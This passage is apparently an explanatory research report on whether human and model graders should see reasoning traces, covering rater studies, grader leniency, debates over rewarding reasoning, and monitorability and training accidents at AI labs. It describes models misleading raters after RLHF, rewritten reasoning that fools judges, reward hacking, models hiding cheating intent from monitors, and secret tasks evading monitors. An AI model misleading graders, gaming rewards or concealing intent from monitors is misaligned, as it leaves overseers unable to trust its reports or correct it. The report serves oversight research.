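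To help with this, Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, a tool that flags suspect sentences and draws links from each one to the earlier sentences it relies on. On the 13 relabelled traces, it caught 80% of the sentences that people had marked as wrong, but only 31% of its flags were correct. In a trace with ten wrong sentences, it would raise about 26 flags, 18 of them false. GPT-5, simply prompted to judge each sentence, caught fewer errors (66%), but more of its flags were correct (43%). With either method, a rater who read only the flagged sentences would save time but miss some errors.

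Sixteen people tried the tool on two flawed traces and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. No comparison group worked from plain text, and the team reported ratings instead of how often people found the right step. The format people liked best in Lim and colleagues' study was poor for locating errors, so high ratings are weak evidence that the tool improves accuracy.

The interviews did produce two useful cases. In a 97-step subtraction problem, a mathematics undergraduate followed the links back from the wrong answer to a step where the model should have borrowed from the thousands digit but hadn't reduced it. In the other, a model answering a baseball question introduced a player's statistics with phrases like "but I'm not sure", then treated them as established in later steps, though it had found no new evidence.

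Raters can easily miss the baseball error when they judge one step at a time, because each later step follows from the one before. To catch it, they have to remember the original doubt, which requires the whole prefix but not the ending.

### Agreement, time and cost

Expert raters still disagree. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level mathematical training to find the first error in solutions written by language models. On competition problems, the experts were slower and less reliable when they weren't sure how to solve the problem. The team then gave them reference solutions but still asked them to find the first error. This is a rare case of a developer showing raters more information and explaining why, but the team published no measurements from before and after the change.

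Three experts marked each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth until three gave the same verdict, and discarded the solution if no three agreed. The table shows how often the first three experts agreed on the solutions the team kept. The last column shows what share of the solutions with right answers contained a faulty step, as trace B does.

| Problems | First three agreed, flawed solutions | First three agreed, sound solutions | Faulty step despite a right answer |
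|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Experts agree less often on flawed solutions partly because they can blame different steps, whereas there is only one way to mark a solution as sound. The table overstates how often the experts agreed, because it leaves out the roughly 30% of solutions that the team discarded. With those included, the first three experts agreed on a little under half of all the solutions they marked.

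As the last column shows, right answers to easy problems almost always come with sound working, so a developer loses little by checking only the answer. On the hardest set, however, more than half of the right answers came with a faulty step. Reading the working is therefore most useful on the problems where experts agree least about it. The models that wrote these solutions date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may make such errors less often on the same problems.

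Annotators also disagree outside mathematics. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), three annotators looked for the first wrong step in scientific and logical reasoning. In 8% to 28% of the solutions that the team kept, depending on the category, only two of the three agreed. The team discarded about 15% of all solutions.

*Hard2Verify* gives the best record of how long careful marking takes. Pandit and colleagues employed 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. A solution took 90 minutes to mark on average and another 63 to review, and the longest took up to four hours. The annotators had official solutions and could use mathematical software and language models. The first marking alone works out at nearly ten minutes a step, about 50 times as long as the students in Zhou and colleagues' study spent on a step of grade-school maths.

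Marking and reviewing as many solutions as PRM800K contains, at 153 minutes each, would take about 190,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 95 people. That estimate is for tidy proofs, and no developer could have experts check the full traces of a reasoning model this way for more than a small sample.

Raters would spend less time if they stopped at the first error, especially when errors come early. Zheng and colleagues found that a large share of first errors occur in the opening few steps, even in olympiad-level solutions. But raters still have to read a solution with no errors to the end, so stopping early saves less time as the policy improves.

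Tiredness could make all these figures worse, but the experiments are poorly suited to measuring it. Zhou and colleagues' students spent about ten minutes on their ten solutions, while some annotators work on one proof for up to four hours and then start another. Long traces may need shorter shifts or a second reader for the later parts, but these studies tried neither.

### Reading how a model reached its answer

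A rater can also read a trace to work out what the model relied on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this, using traces that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for grade-school problems. They first established which sentences depended on which, using a removal test:

1. Choose a sentence in the trace as the target.
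2. Delete one earlier sentence and keep everything else that came before the target.
3. Have the model write the next sentence again, always choosing the most probable token so that chance plays no part.
4. If the new sentence means something clearly different from the target, the target depended on the deleted sentence.

Eighty people then answered 50 questions each. They saw the trace up to the target sentence and picked which of four earlier sentences it depended on. They also got a hint showing how the target would have begun without the sentence it depended on. Participants averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Taking more time didn't help, and neither did a background in science or experience with AI.

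People often agreed on the wrong sentence. At least half of them chose the same option on 25 of the questions, and that option was right only 40% of the time.

One example shows why the task was difficult. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model continues with "So first, maybe I should find" instead of the target sentence.

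Most readers would look for the sentence that supplies the fact. Deleting it changes nothing, because the model can still read the 60 metres in the problem. The model's next step does change when the filler is deleted, though the model might well have mentioned the 60 metres a sentence or two later. The removal test therefore counts changes in the order of the work as dependence and misses support available to the model in two places. This definition accounts for some of the participants' low score. They scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is below chance, as one might expect if they were consistently looking for something else.

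The result has little bearing on whether people can judge if a step is valid. A rater can check whether 5x = 6x − 14 follows from 5x = 2(3x − 7) by expanding the bracket, without knowing which earlier words led the model to write the line or whether it would have written the line without them.

Reading a trace may not show a developer how the model reached its decision. Suppose the trace for a loan decision mentions both cash flow and nationality. A reader can judge whether the cash-flow argument is sound, but can't tell from the text whether the decision would have changed without the mention of nationality. Deleting the mention and running the model again would test this better than asking more people to read the trace.

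### When training has shaped the text

In all the studies described so far, people read text from models that had not been trained to win their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of such training. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on two small models that are now several generations old.

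In the first task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Raters saw the passage, the options and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests of their own. Only the model changed between the rounds before and after training, while raters were shown the same kind of material, asked the same question and given the same time limit.

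| Task and training reward | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model trained on ratings of such arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

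Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but raters approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

The raters put in at least as much effort after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained models' answers were harder to judge. These models invented or cherry-picked evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs tended to fail the first one.

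When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flaws in the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The team acknowledged that they asked people only whether the output was correct, and that more detailed feedback might be more reliable.

Zhou and colleagues and Lim and colleagues later took up part of that suggestion. They gave people step-by-step reasoning instead of arguments for an answer, and asked them to name the faulty step. But the researchers planted the errors themselves and did not train a model on the readers' verdicts. High scores on planted errors show that people can find mistakes nobody has tried to hide, and may not carry over to a model that is rewarded whenever a rater misses a mistake.

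In the invented example from the theory of partial views, admitting failure was the better strategy only if raters missed fewer than 25% of disguised flaws. Wen and colleagues' raters accepted more than 25% of wrong outputs even before training, and about half to two-thirds afterwards. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but these figures suggest that a developer should measure this rate again during training rather than rely on a qualifying test that raters passed at the start.

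### Which tasks suit which view

Showing raters the whole chain of thought makes sense when the solution is short and they know the subject. Reading it takes about a minute, and people can usually say which step is wrong. Plain steps are safer than a format that adds a plan or template. Asking for the first wrong step, rather than a yes-or-no verdict, also helps the developer catch raters who reject solutions out of general suspicion.

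Raters also need to see the whole chain of thought for hard proofs if the developer cares about the derivation, because the answer is weaker evidence about the working on harder problems. They should have a reference solution as well. The developer has to plan for several raters and hours per solution, and should expect to discard a sizeable share of the labels.

When a reasoning model's trace is long, asking raters a narrower question is usually a better use of their time. A rater could read until the first error that the model doesn't correct later, or check a few sections that a program has flagged. If the developer only needs to know whether the model has finished or is repeating itself, a glance at the latest part of the trace may be enough, as it was for the students who guided Think-with-Me. Any of these shortcuts can miss a guess that the model later treats as fact, so a rater who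 checks a late section should also see where its main premises came from.

Whichever approach a developer takes, it is a poor idea to ask raters which earlier sentence made the model write a later one, or how much a step helped. The developer can answer both questions more reliably by changing the trace and rerunning the model, and use raters only to judge whether the reasoning is sound.

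## Experiments with model graders given or denied the reasoning

To find out whether a reasoning trace helps graders, a developer must have the same answers judged with and without it. People remember answers they have already judged, so each version needs a separate group of raters. A model grader retains nothing between calls, so the same model can judge both versions. It is also cheaper. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) estimates that judging one model-written explanation costs about $0.60 with three people and $0.017 with a model.

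### Discernment and leniency

A grader's accuracy can change because it gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because it accepts more or fewer of both. Signal detection theory separates these causes. It assumes that the grader's impression of how correct each answer is can be written as a number. Right answers get higher numbers on average than wrong ones, but their numbers overlap, and the grader accepts every answer above some threshold.

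A hit here means accepting a right answer, and a false alarm means accepting a wrong one. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discernment is

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms),

which is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. A grader that can't tell right from wrong has d′ = 0. The leniency threshold is

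c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2.

It is negative for a lenient grader and positive for a strict one.

Suppose a grader accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones without the trace, and 90% and 47% with it. Its discernment is about 1.37 without the trace (0.84 + 0.52) and almost the same with it (1.28 + 0.08). Its threshold drops from −0.16 to −0.60, so the trace has only made the grader more lenient.

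Accuracy would be a confusing measure of this change. If half the answers are right, accuracy falls from 75% to 71.5%, but if nine in ten are right, it rises from 79% to 86.3%. Depending on how hard the test problems were, a developer could conclude that traces hurt or that they help.

The formula for d′ assumes that impressions of right and wrong answers are equally spread out. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, applied a version without that assumption to three language models. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, changed both their thresholds and their discernment, so the two don't always vary independently.

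### Accounts that make graders stricter

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models review an assistant's restaurant recommendations. In one of the 19 tasks, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville that is good on budget, food and service. Each model sees four candidates and some review excerpts, then accepts or rejects the assistant's recommendation. Each wrong recommendation breaks exactly one requirement, and at least one of the excerpts always reveals the problem.

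The experiment varied only what the grader saw of the assistant's work: no account, a four-step summary, a detailed walkthrough, or the walkthrough plus a statement that the assistant had double-checked a particular requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, this was the requirement it broke. A template produced these accounts, so they were not the reasoning that led to the recommendation. The team counts rejecting an error as a hit, so the table reverses their figures to match the definitions above.

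| Account shown | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong ones accepted | d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 1% | 2.42 | 0.94 |
| Summary | 50% | 1% | 2.25 | 1.12 |
| Detailed | 40% | 0% | 2.66 | 1.59 |
| Detailed, with the double-checking statement | 40% | 0% | 2.68 | 1.58 |

In this experiment, a thorough-looking account made graders more suspicious, not more gullible as people often worry. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, entirely because they rejected more good work. There is no sign that their ability to tell good work from bad (d′) fell, though the d′ values are imprecise because the graders accepted only about four wrong recommendations even without an account.

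The effect also depended heavily on the grader. A Qwen model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%, while two Claude models went from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. The Qwen model's stated confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, so a developer couldn't have used confidence to filter out the mistakes.

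Part of this suspicion was reasonable, because the excerpts in these conditions didn't name the restaurant they described. The graders gave that as the reason for about 60% of the wrongful rejections, and stopped doing so when Chen and colleagues labelled each excerpt with its restaurant. With labels, the Qwen model rejected 25% of correct recommendations without an account and 65% with the longest one, so the labels reduced wrongful rejections but didn't stop the increase. In about half of the remaining wrongful rejections, the model treated a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed it.

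At the rates in the table, with equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, a detailed account is worth showing only if accepting an error is about 15 times as bad as rejecting good work. That ratio could change if the errors were hidden, since these graders could always see the disproof.

### Fluent reasoning and wrong answers

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had model graders judge the same answers with and without real reasoning traces. The graders were told to accept an answer only if they were sure of it. One test had 500 short factual questions. The table gives acceptance rates and discernment calculated from the published results, with the figure without the trace first.

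| Grader | Model that answered | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 58.2% → 33.2% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 63.4% → 76.2% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 75.8% → 84.0% | 1.88 → 1.59 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94% → 97% | 17% → 87% | 88.0% → 51.6% | 2.50 → 0.68 |
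| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92% → 78% | 12% → 63% | 90.0% → 55.8% | 2.59 → 0.42 |

Weak graders such as Qwen3-8B accepted far more wrong answers once they saw the reasoning. Strong graders were more selective with Qwen3-8B's traces, and Tu and colleagues conclude that they can partly use reasoning as evidence. The strong graders' accuracy did rise, but they didn't get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude became stricter, which raises accuracy when only 23% of the answers are right.

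d′ fell for all ten graders that judged Qwen3-8B's answers to these questions. Any one of the smaller drops could be due to chance, because only 116 of the answers were right, and the ten results aren't independent, because the graders judged the same answers. Still, the results give little reason to think the traces helped the graders tell right answers from wrong ones.

The results in the last two rows are much worse. DeepSeek-V3.1's traces led even the strong graders to accept most of its wrong answers. Tu and colleagues suspect that its reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong, though they didn't test this explanation directly.

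On grade-school maths, leniency raised accuracy instead. With the trace, Qwen3-8B's accuracy in grading its own answers rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. But 94% of those answers were right, so a grader that accepted everything would have done almost as well, and Qwen3-8B accepted 99%. Tu and colleagues also built a set of harder maths problems with 70 right and 70 wrong answers, on which the trace lowered accuracy for five of six graders.

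A further experiment tested fluency by inserting true but irrelevant facts into the traces. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the facts came at the start and to 39.2% when they came at the end. The answers hadn't changed, so the grader was responding to how coherent the text was.

These graders are older models and had to give a verdict without reasoning first, which probably made them easier to sway. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared graders with and without a reasoning stage and found that reasoning made them more accurate and less prone to several biases. On a multilingual test, the average score was 84.45 with reasoning and 75.57 without.

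### Reasoning rewritten to look successful

Training against a grader gives a policy an incentive to write traces that win approval, which the models in the last two experiments lacked. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) simulates the effect of this incentive using 800 attempts by AI agents at tasks on websites. The researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning but left every action and screenshot unchanged. Nine models then judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

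Rewriting the reasoning raised the share of failed attempts that graders accepted by up to 90% in relative terms, and by 20 to 30 percentage points for the more susceptible graders. Changes to content had a larger effect than changes to style. The graders could have caught the false claims from the actions and screenshots, but they often relied on the reasoning instead.

The remedies helped only partly. Warning graders not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the rise from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 points for two other models, but only from 36 to 32 points for a fourth. Giving graders a list of requirements to check helped less consistently. Letting one Claude model reason for longer before giving its verdict cut the rise from about 36 points to 22.

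Most of these gains came with more rejections of real successes. Warnings strong enough to help, or removing the reasoning altogether, lowered the share of real successes that graders accepted by 10 to 20 points. The researchers conclude that the remedies mainly made graders stricter. Removing honest reasoning also lowered one grader's acceptance rate on real successes by about 13 points, perhaps because the purpose of some actions was unclear without it.

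For rewritten traces, the experiment measured only false alarms, which are not enough to calculate d′. But an agent would gain most by making its failures look more convincing, since it has little need to do so for its successes. If it did this only for failures, discernment would fall.

### When the trace contains a record of what happened

A trace helps a grader tell good work from bad when it supplies facts that the grader can't get elsewhere. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) made 637 pairs of runs by a personal-assistant agent, each pairing a clean run with one that had a planted fault. They tested two existing graders with and without the full execution trace, which records the agent's actions and its tools' outputs.

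| Grader | Clean runs accepted | Faulty runs accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | 32% → 87% | 49% → 16% | −0.44 → 2.12 |
| Gandalf | 57% → 93% | 48% → 26% | 0.23 → 2.12 |

Both graders started near or below chance and ended with the same discernment. A large gain was likely because many of the planted faults were visible only in the trace. This trace also differs from a reasoning trace because it includes tool output.

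Even with full access, the graders didn't compare one source with another. When the fault was a conflict between the agent's claims and the final state of the user's data, both graders flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. Sanayei and colleagues built a grader that searches the trace and the final state for relevant passages, then checks each claim against its source. It accepted 98% of clean runs and 3% of faulty ones.

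They also varied how much of the trace their own grader saw. Without any of it, the grader's score fell by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they gave it the whole trace instead of letting it search, the score rose by only 0.01 and the cost tripled. So a grader that can search the trace does nearly as well with a small part of it as with all of it.

*AgentLTL* (2026) also found that graders need evidence when judging answers about software repositories. A grader that saw only the question and answer had to rely on what it already knew about the code, and only about one in ten of the answers it accepted from one small model was right. Showing the grader the trace didn't solve every problem, because the small model sometimes read real files and then answered about the wrong place in the code.

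In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), graders shown the reasoning also detected a model's reliance on a hint in its prompt much more often than graders shown only the final answer. In the examples the researchers examined, the reasoning spelled out the link to the hint, but the answer left it out.

### Finding the faulty step

A grader can judge an answer without finding where the reasoning went wrong. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, tested this with 450 solutions from PRM800K in which human raters had marked every step as correct and helpful. They replaced one step near the middle of each solution with a plausible version that didn't follow from the steps before it.

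In the first test, graders received the solution up to a chosen step and judged whether that step followed. In the second, they received the whole solution and had to identify the faulty step or report that there was none. The tests therefore differed in both the material graders received and the task they performed.

| Grader | Prefix: faulty step flagged | Prefix: sound step flagged | Whole: faulty solution flagged | Whole: sound solution flagged | Whole: right step named |
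|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

In the prefix test, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors. It was stricter than GPT-4.1 but no more discerning, as both had a d′ of 2.15. The most discerning grader was o4-mini, with a d′ of 2.66.

All three graders flagged far more sound material when they saw whole solutions. In the first test, however, the graders knew which step to check, so the result doesn't show that prefixes are better for checking a whole solution. The median solution had 13 steps. If GPT-4.1 checked each step separately and its false alarms were independent, it would flag 79% of sound solutions, more than the 54.9% it flagged when reading them whole.

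When graders missed the exact step, they often came close, and they tended to pick a step that was too early. In the solutions they flagged, 76% to 81% of their choices were within two steps of the planted error. Errors were easier for o4-mini to catch in steps with more mathematical symbols than in steps written mostly in words.

The graders had more trouble with missing steps than with wrong ones. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution and asked the graders to score its completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the graders' average scores ranged from 2.9 to 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave 2.2 when it could also see which steps were missing. With such graders, a policy would probably lose few points if it learned to skip a line where it might make a mistake, like 5x = 6x + 14 in trace B.

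A solution can also fail without containing a false line. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) used a program to check the arithmetic in reasoning traces and found that 67.1% of failed traces contained no false equation. When the model had chosen the wrong plan, the program raised fewer alarms than on correct traces.

On long, difficult proofs, even strong graders miss many bad steps. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the olympiad solutions that experts had marked for *Hard2Verify*. Its main score combines the share of bad steps a grader flags with the share of good steps it passes. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. About 82% of the steps Opus flagged were bad, but it found only 62.5% of the bad steps.

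Three copies of a small open model read each solution separately, then debated the errors they had found. Together they scored 82.3, about 13 points more than the best copy alone, at 16% of the cost of one reading by Opus. The gain came mainly from finding more bad steps. Majority voting did badly because the graders seldom flagged exactly the same step. Pooling everything they had flagged gave most of the benefit.

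Wang and colleagues also had a panel of models check 1,920 traces another model produced on the 2026 AIME. The panel flagged 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers and 505 of the 1,536 with right ones. Some of those 505 may contain real errors, as trace B does, but no one checked the panel's verdicts by hand.

### From model graders to people

None of these experiments had people judge the same items with and without the reasoning. They show that seeing the reasoning can shift a grader's threshold without improving its discernment. The threshold moved in both directions for models, so we can't predict from these results which way it would move for human raters.

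People may also start out more lenient than model graders. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed 65 cases in which their grader disagreed with human annotators, and in 48 of them the grader had read a requirement more strictly. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, 33 of 42 disagreements were over explanations that the model rejected and most people accepted. A grader that seems stricter than people may therefore be a poor guide to how lenient people would become after reading a fluent trace.

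People may skim a long trace that a model would read in full, but an expert in the subject may be harder to persuade than the weak graders in Tu and colleagues' experiment. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong outputs from models trained to win their approval, which suggests that people can be persuaded too.

A developer could measure the effect by giving two groups of raters the same answers, showing the traces to only one group, and recording how many right and wrong answers each group accepts. The test needs to be fairly large. At the rates in the invented example, if 100 right and 100 wrong answers were each judged once with the traces and once without, the standard error on the difference in d′ would be about 0.29, so a real change of 0.3 could easily go unnoticed.

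## What AI developers show their graders

The graders' verdicts in those experiments had no further effect. In training, a verdict becomes a reward, so if the grader reads the trace, the model being trained may learn to write traces that the grader rates highly. Researchers disagree about whether developers should want this.

### The dispute over rewarding reasoning

Stuhlmüller and Byun, then at the research nonprofit Ought, argued for rewarding reasoning in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They warned that a system trained on results learns to exploit whatever measures the results, which becomes more dangerous as systems grow more capable. They wanted AI systems to work in steps that people can understand and supervise directly. This would also help with long-range forecasts and policy decisions, where nobody can check the result in time to use it for training. OpenAI also argued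 for rewarding reasoning when it published its PRM800K results a year later.

Korbak and colleagues consider a trace more valuable if nobody has rewarded it. If the reward depends only on the answer, training treats the trace much like the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word. Any text that helps the model reach a good answer can survive training, including text that would lose reward if it appeared in the answer, such as a plan to cheat. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising what a model writes in its visible reasoning can teach it to hide its intent. Leaving the trace ungraded doesn't fully protect it, because pressure on a model's outputs can spread to its reasoning.

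The two sides tend to have different faults in mind. If a penalty teaches the policy to leave out the line 5x = 6x + 14, a reader can still check whether the next line follows from the one before. But if a grader penalises a remark such as "the tests cover only two cases, so I'll just return those two answers", and the policy stops writing such remarks but still cheats, the reader has lost the clearest sign of the cheating. The same reward can therefore improve the trace as a piece of work while making it worse evidence of what the policy is doing.

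It also matters why the model wrote the text. Korbak and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model has to write down, because it needs the text as working memory, from reasoning that it merely tends to write down. A long plan is hard to carry out without notes, but the model could leave out a passing remark about its own goals with little effect on the answer.

Korbak and colleagues think that rewarding good reasoning might, in some versions, make models much better aligned, though they are far from sure of it. They also accept that a developer might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a dramatic improvement. So the disagreement is partly about how much a given reward changes what the model does and how much it changes only what the model writes. They list this as an open research question.

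### Published policies

In the final stage of training R1, DeepSeek had reward models judge different parts of the output. One judged helpfulness from the final summary alone, to interfere less with the reasoning. Another judged harmlessness from the whole response, including the reasoning trace. DeepSeek had already dropped process reward models, partly for fear of reward hacking, but it still let this judgement of the trace affect training. That is understandable because R1's users can read the trace, so harmful text there reaches them too.

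In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method for teaching models to reason about written safety rules. A grader first read the model's reasoning and answers and picked good examples for the model to imitate. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the grader saw the answers but not the reasoning. This avoids rewarding the reasoning directly, though choosing examples by their reasoning still teaches the model what reasoning should look like.

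OpenAI generally aims to avoid applying "strong optimization pressure" directly to reasoning traces, which leaves room for weak or indirect pressure. The company also promised to report monitorability for its future frontier reasoning models as long as monitorability remains an important part of its safety strategy.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it was continuing its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. In its later risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, it writes more specifically that it doesn't train against monitoring of traces or activations, with two exceptions. One is that filters with access to traces screened some of the examples the model learned to imitate, much as in deliberative alignment. The other is an accident, described below.

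Anthropic reads its models' training attempts. Separate monitors look for cheating, but their verdicts aren't used as rewards. When a monitor finds a reward hack, staff look for the cause, such as a faulty reward, and fix it. For subtler problems, they recreate the problem in a simple test and try remedies on it, using training data from a different source. They reserve the monitors and audits for a final check, as researchers hold back test data.

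In a trial, a key part of this monitoring detected about 90% of known reward hacks often enough to count them as severe issues. In one hack it couldn't catch reliably, a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it. Korbak and colleagues add that if developers keep fixing the problems they find in traces, over many training runs they may end up favouring models whose traces reveal less.

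They don't recommend for or against showing traces to users. Users who see traces could report problems, but public traces can embarrass the developer or create legal risks, which gives the developer a reason to train the model to produce traces that look safe.

### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a substantial fall in monitorability. In the tests, Astra performed a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. For example, the monitor might be asked whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. OpenAI kept the questions the same and varied what the monitor could see.

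| What the monitor saw besides the task | Astra's monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model |
|---|---|
| Trace only | Lower at most trace lengths |
| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Trace, actions and answers | Lower at most output lengths |

The score, g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. Monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions and answers, and longer traces generally helped.

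Most of the fall came from Astra writing shorter traces, including more that were empty or nearly empty, which left out or weakened the evidence. On most tests the gap narrowed as the traces got longer. It persisted on a test about destructive actions and on one in which a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions. In these cases Astra's trace contained a reason for the answer that looked independent. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way round the constraint.

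OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of reasoning took place. If so, hiding the trace from graders isn't enough to keep it informative. OpenAI hasn't established the cause, but Astra can do much more without writing any reasoning than earlier models could. It is also better at following instructions about how to write its trace, which it did 60.9% of the time in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra's ability grew during reinforcement learning.

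Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. On 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, so less revealing traces could explain part of the improvement. They probably don't explain all of it, because serious cases include actions such as deleting data without permission. Astra also did better on several tests that checked its behaviour directly.

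### Anthropic's accidents

During the training of Mythos Preview, a technical error let reward code see the model's traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning attempts. According to Anthropic, the affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work and a small set of STEM problems. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which predict which response a rater would prefer. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gave no percentages for them at the time.

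Anthropic didn't know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one test, the company replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well, which suggests that the wording didn't contain a hidden code. The test can't show whether the model had stopped mentioning something, because a paraphrase of an incomplete trace is also incomplete.

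Anthropic had made similar errors before. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, counts three incidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought). An earlier error had shown graders the reasoning in under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also been able to see Claude Opus 4's reasoning traces, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

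Anthropic later found more leaks and published new estimates in its August 2026 risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these estimates in *Anthropic Risk Report* and describes them as lower bounds. The new figure for Mythos Preview is below the original 8%, perhaps because it counts only attempts that Anthropic then trained on. The last column of the table shows a person's chance of finding at least one leak by inspecting the exact input to the reward in 100 randomly chosen attempts.

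| Model | Attempts with an exposed trace | Chance that 100 inspections find one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99.5% |

Redwood Research recommends this kind of inspection and estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of work. Inspections would probably have missed the smaller leaks. For those, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the trace in an attempt and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty training tasks would take one person a couple of weeks.

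According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now believes the exposure substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability. The evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can do a secret task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic found no sign that the traces had become less faithful in other ways.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that these accidents aren't the main reason Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. He thinks Claude models don't separate their reasoning sharply from their answers, so training on answers also shapes the reasoning. Redwood points out that Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview didn't rely much on monitorability. Redwood objects more to the repeated failure to carry out an intended safeguard, because the same carelessness elsewhere could matter more.

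### OpenAI's accident

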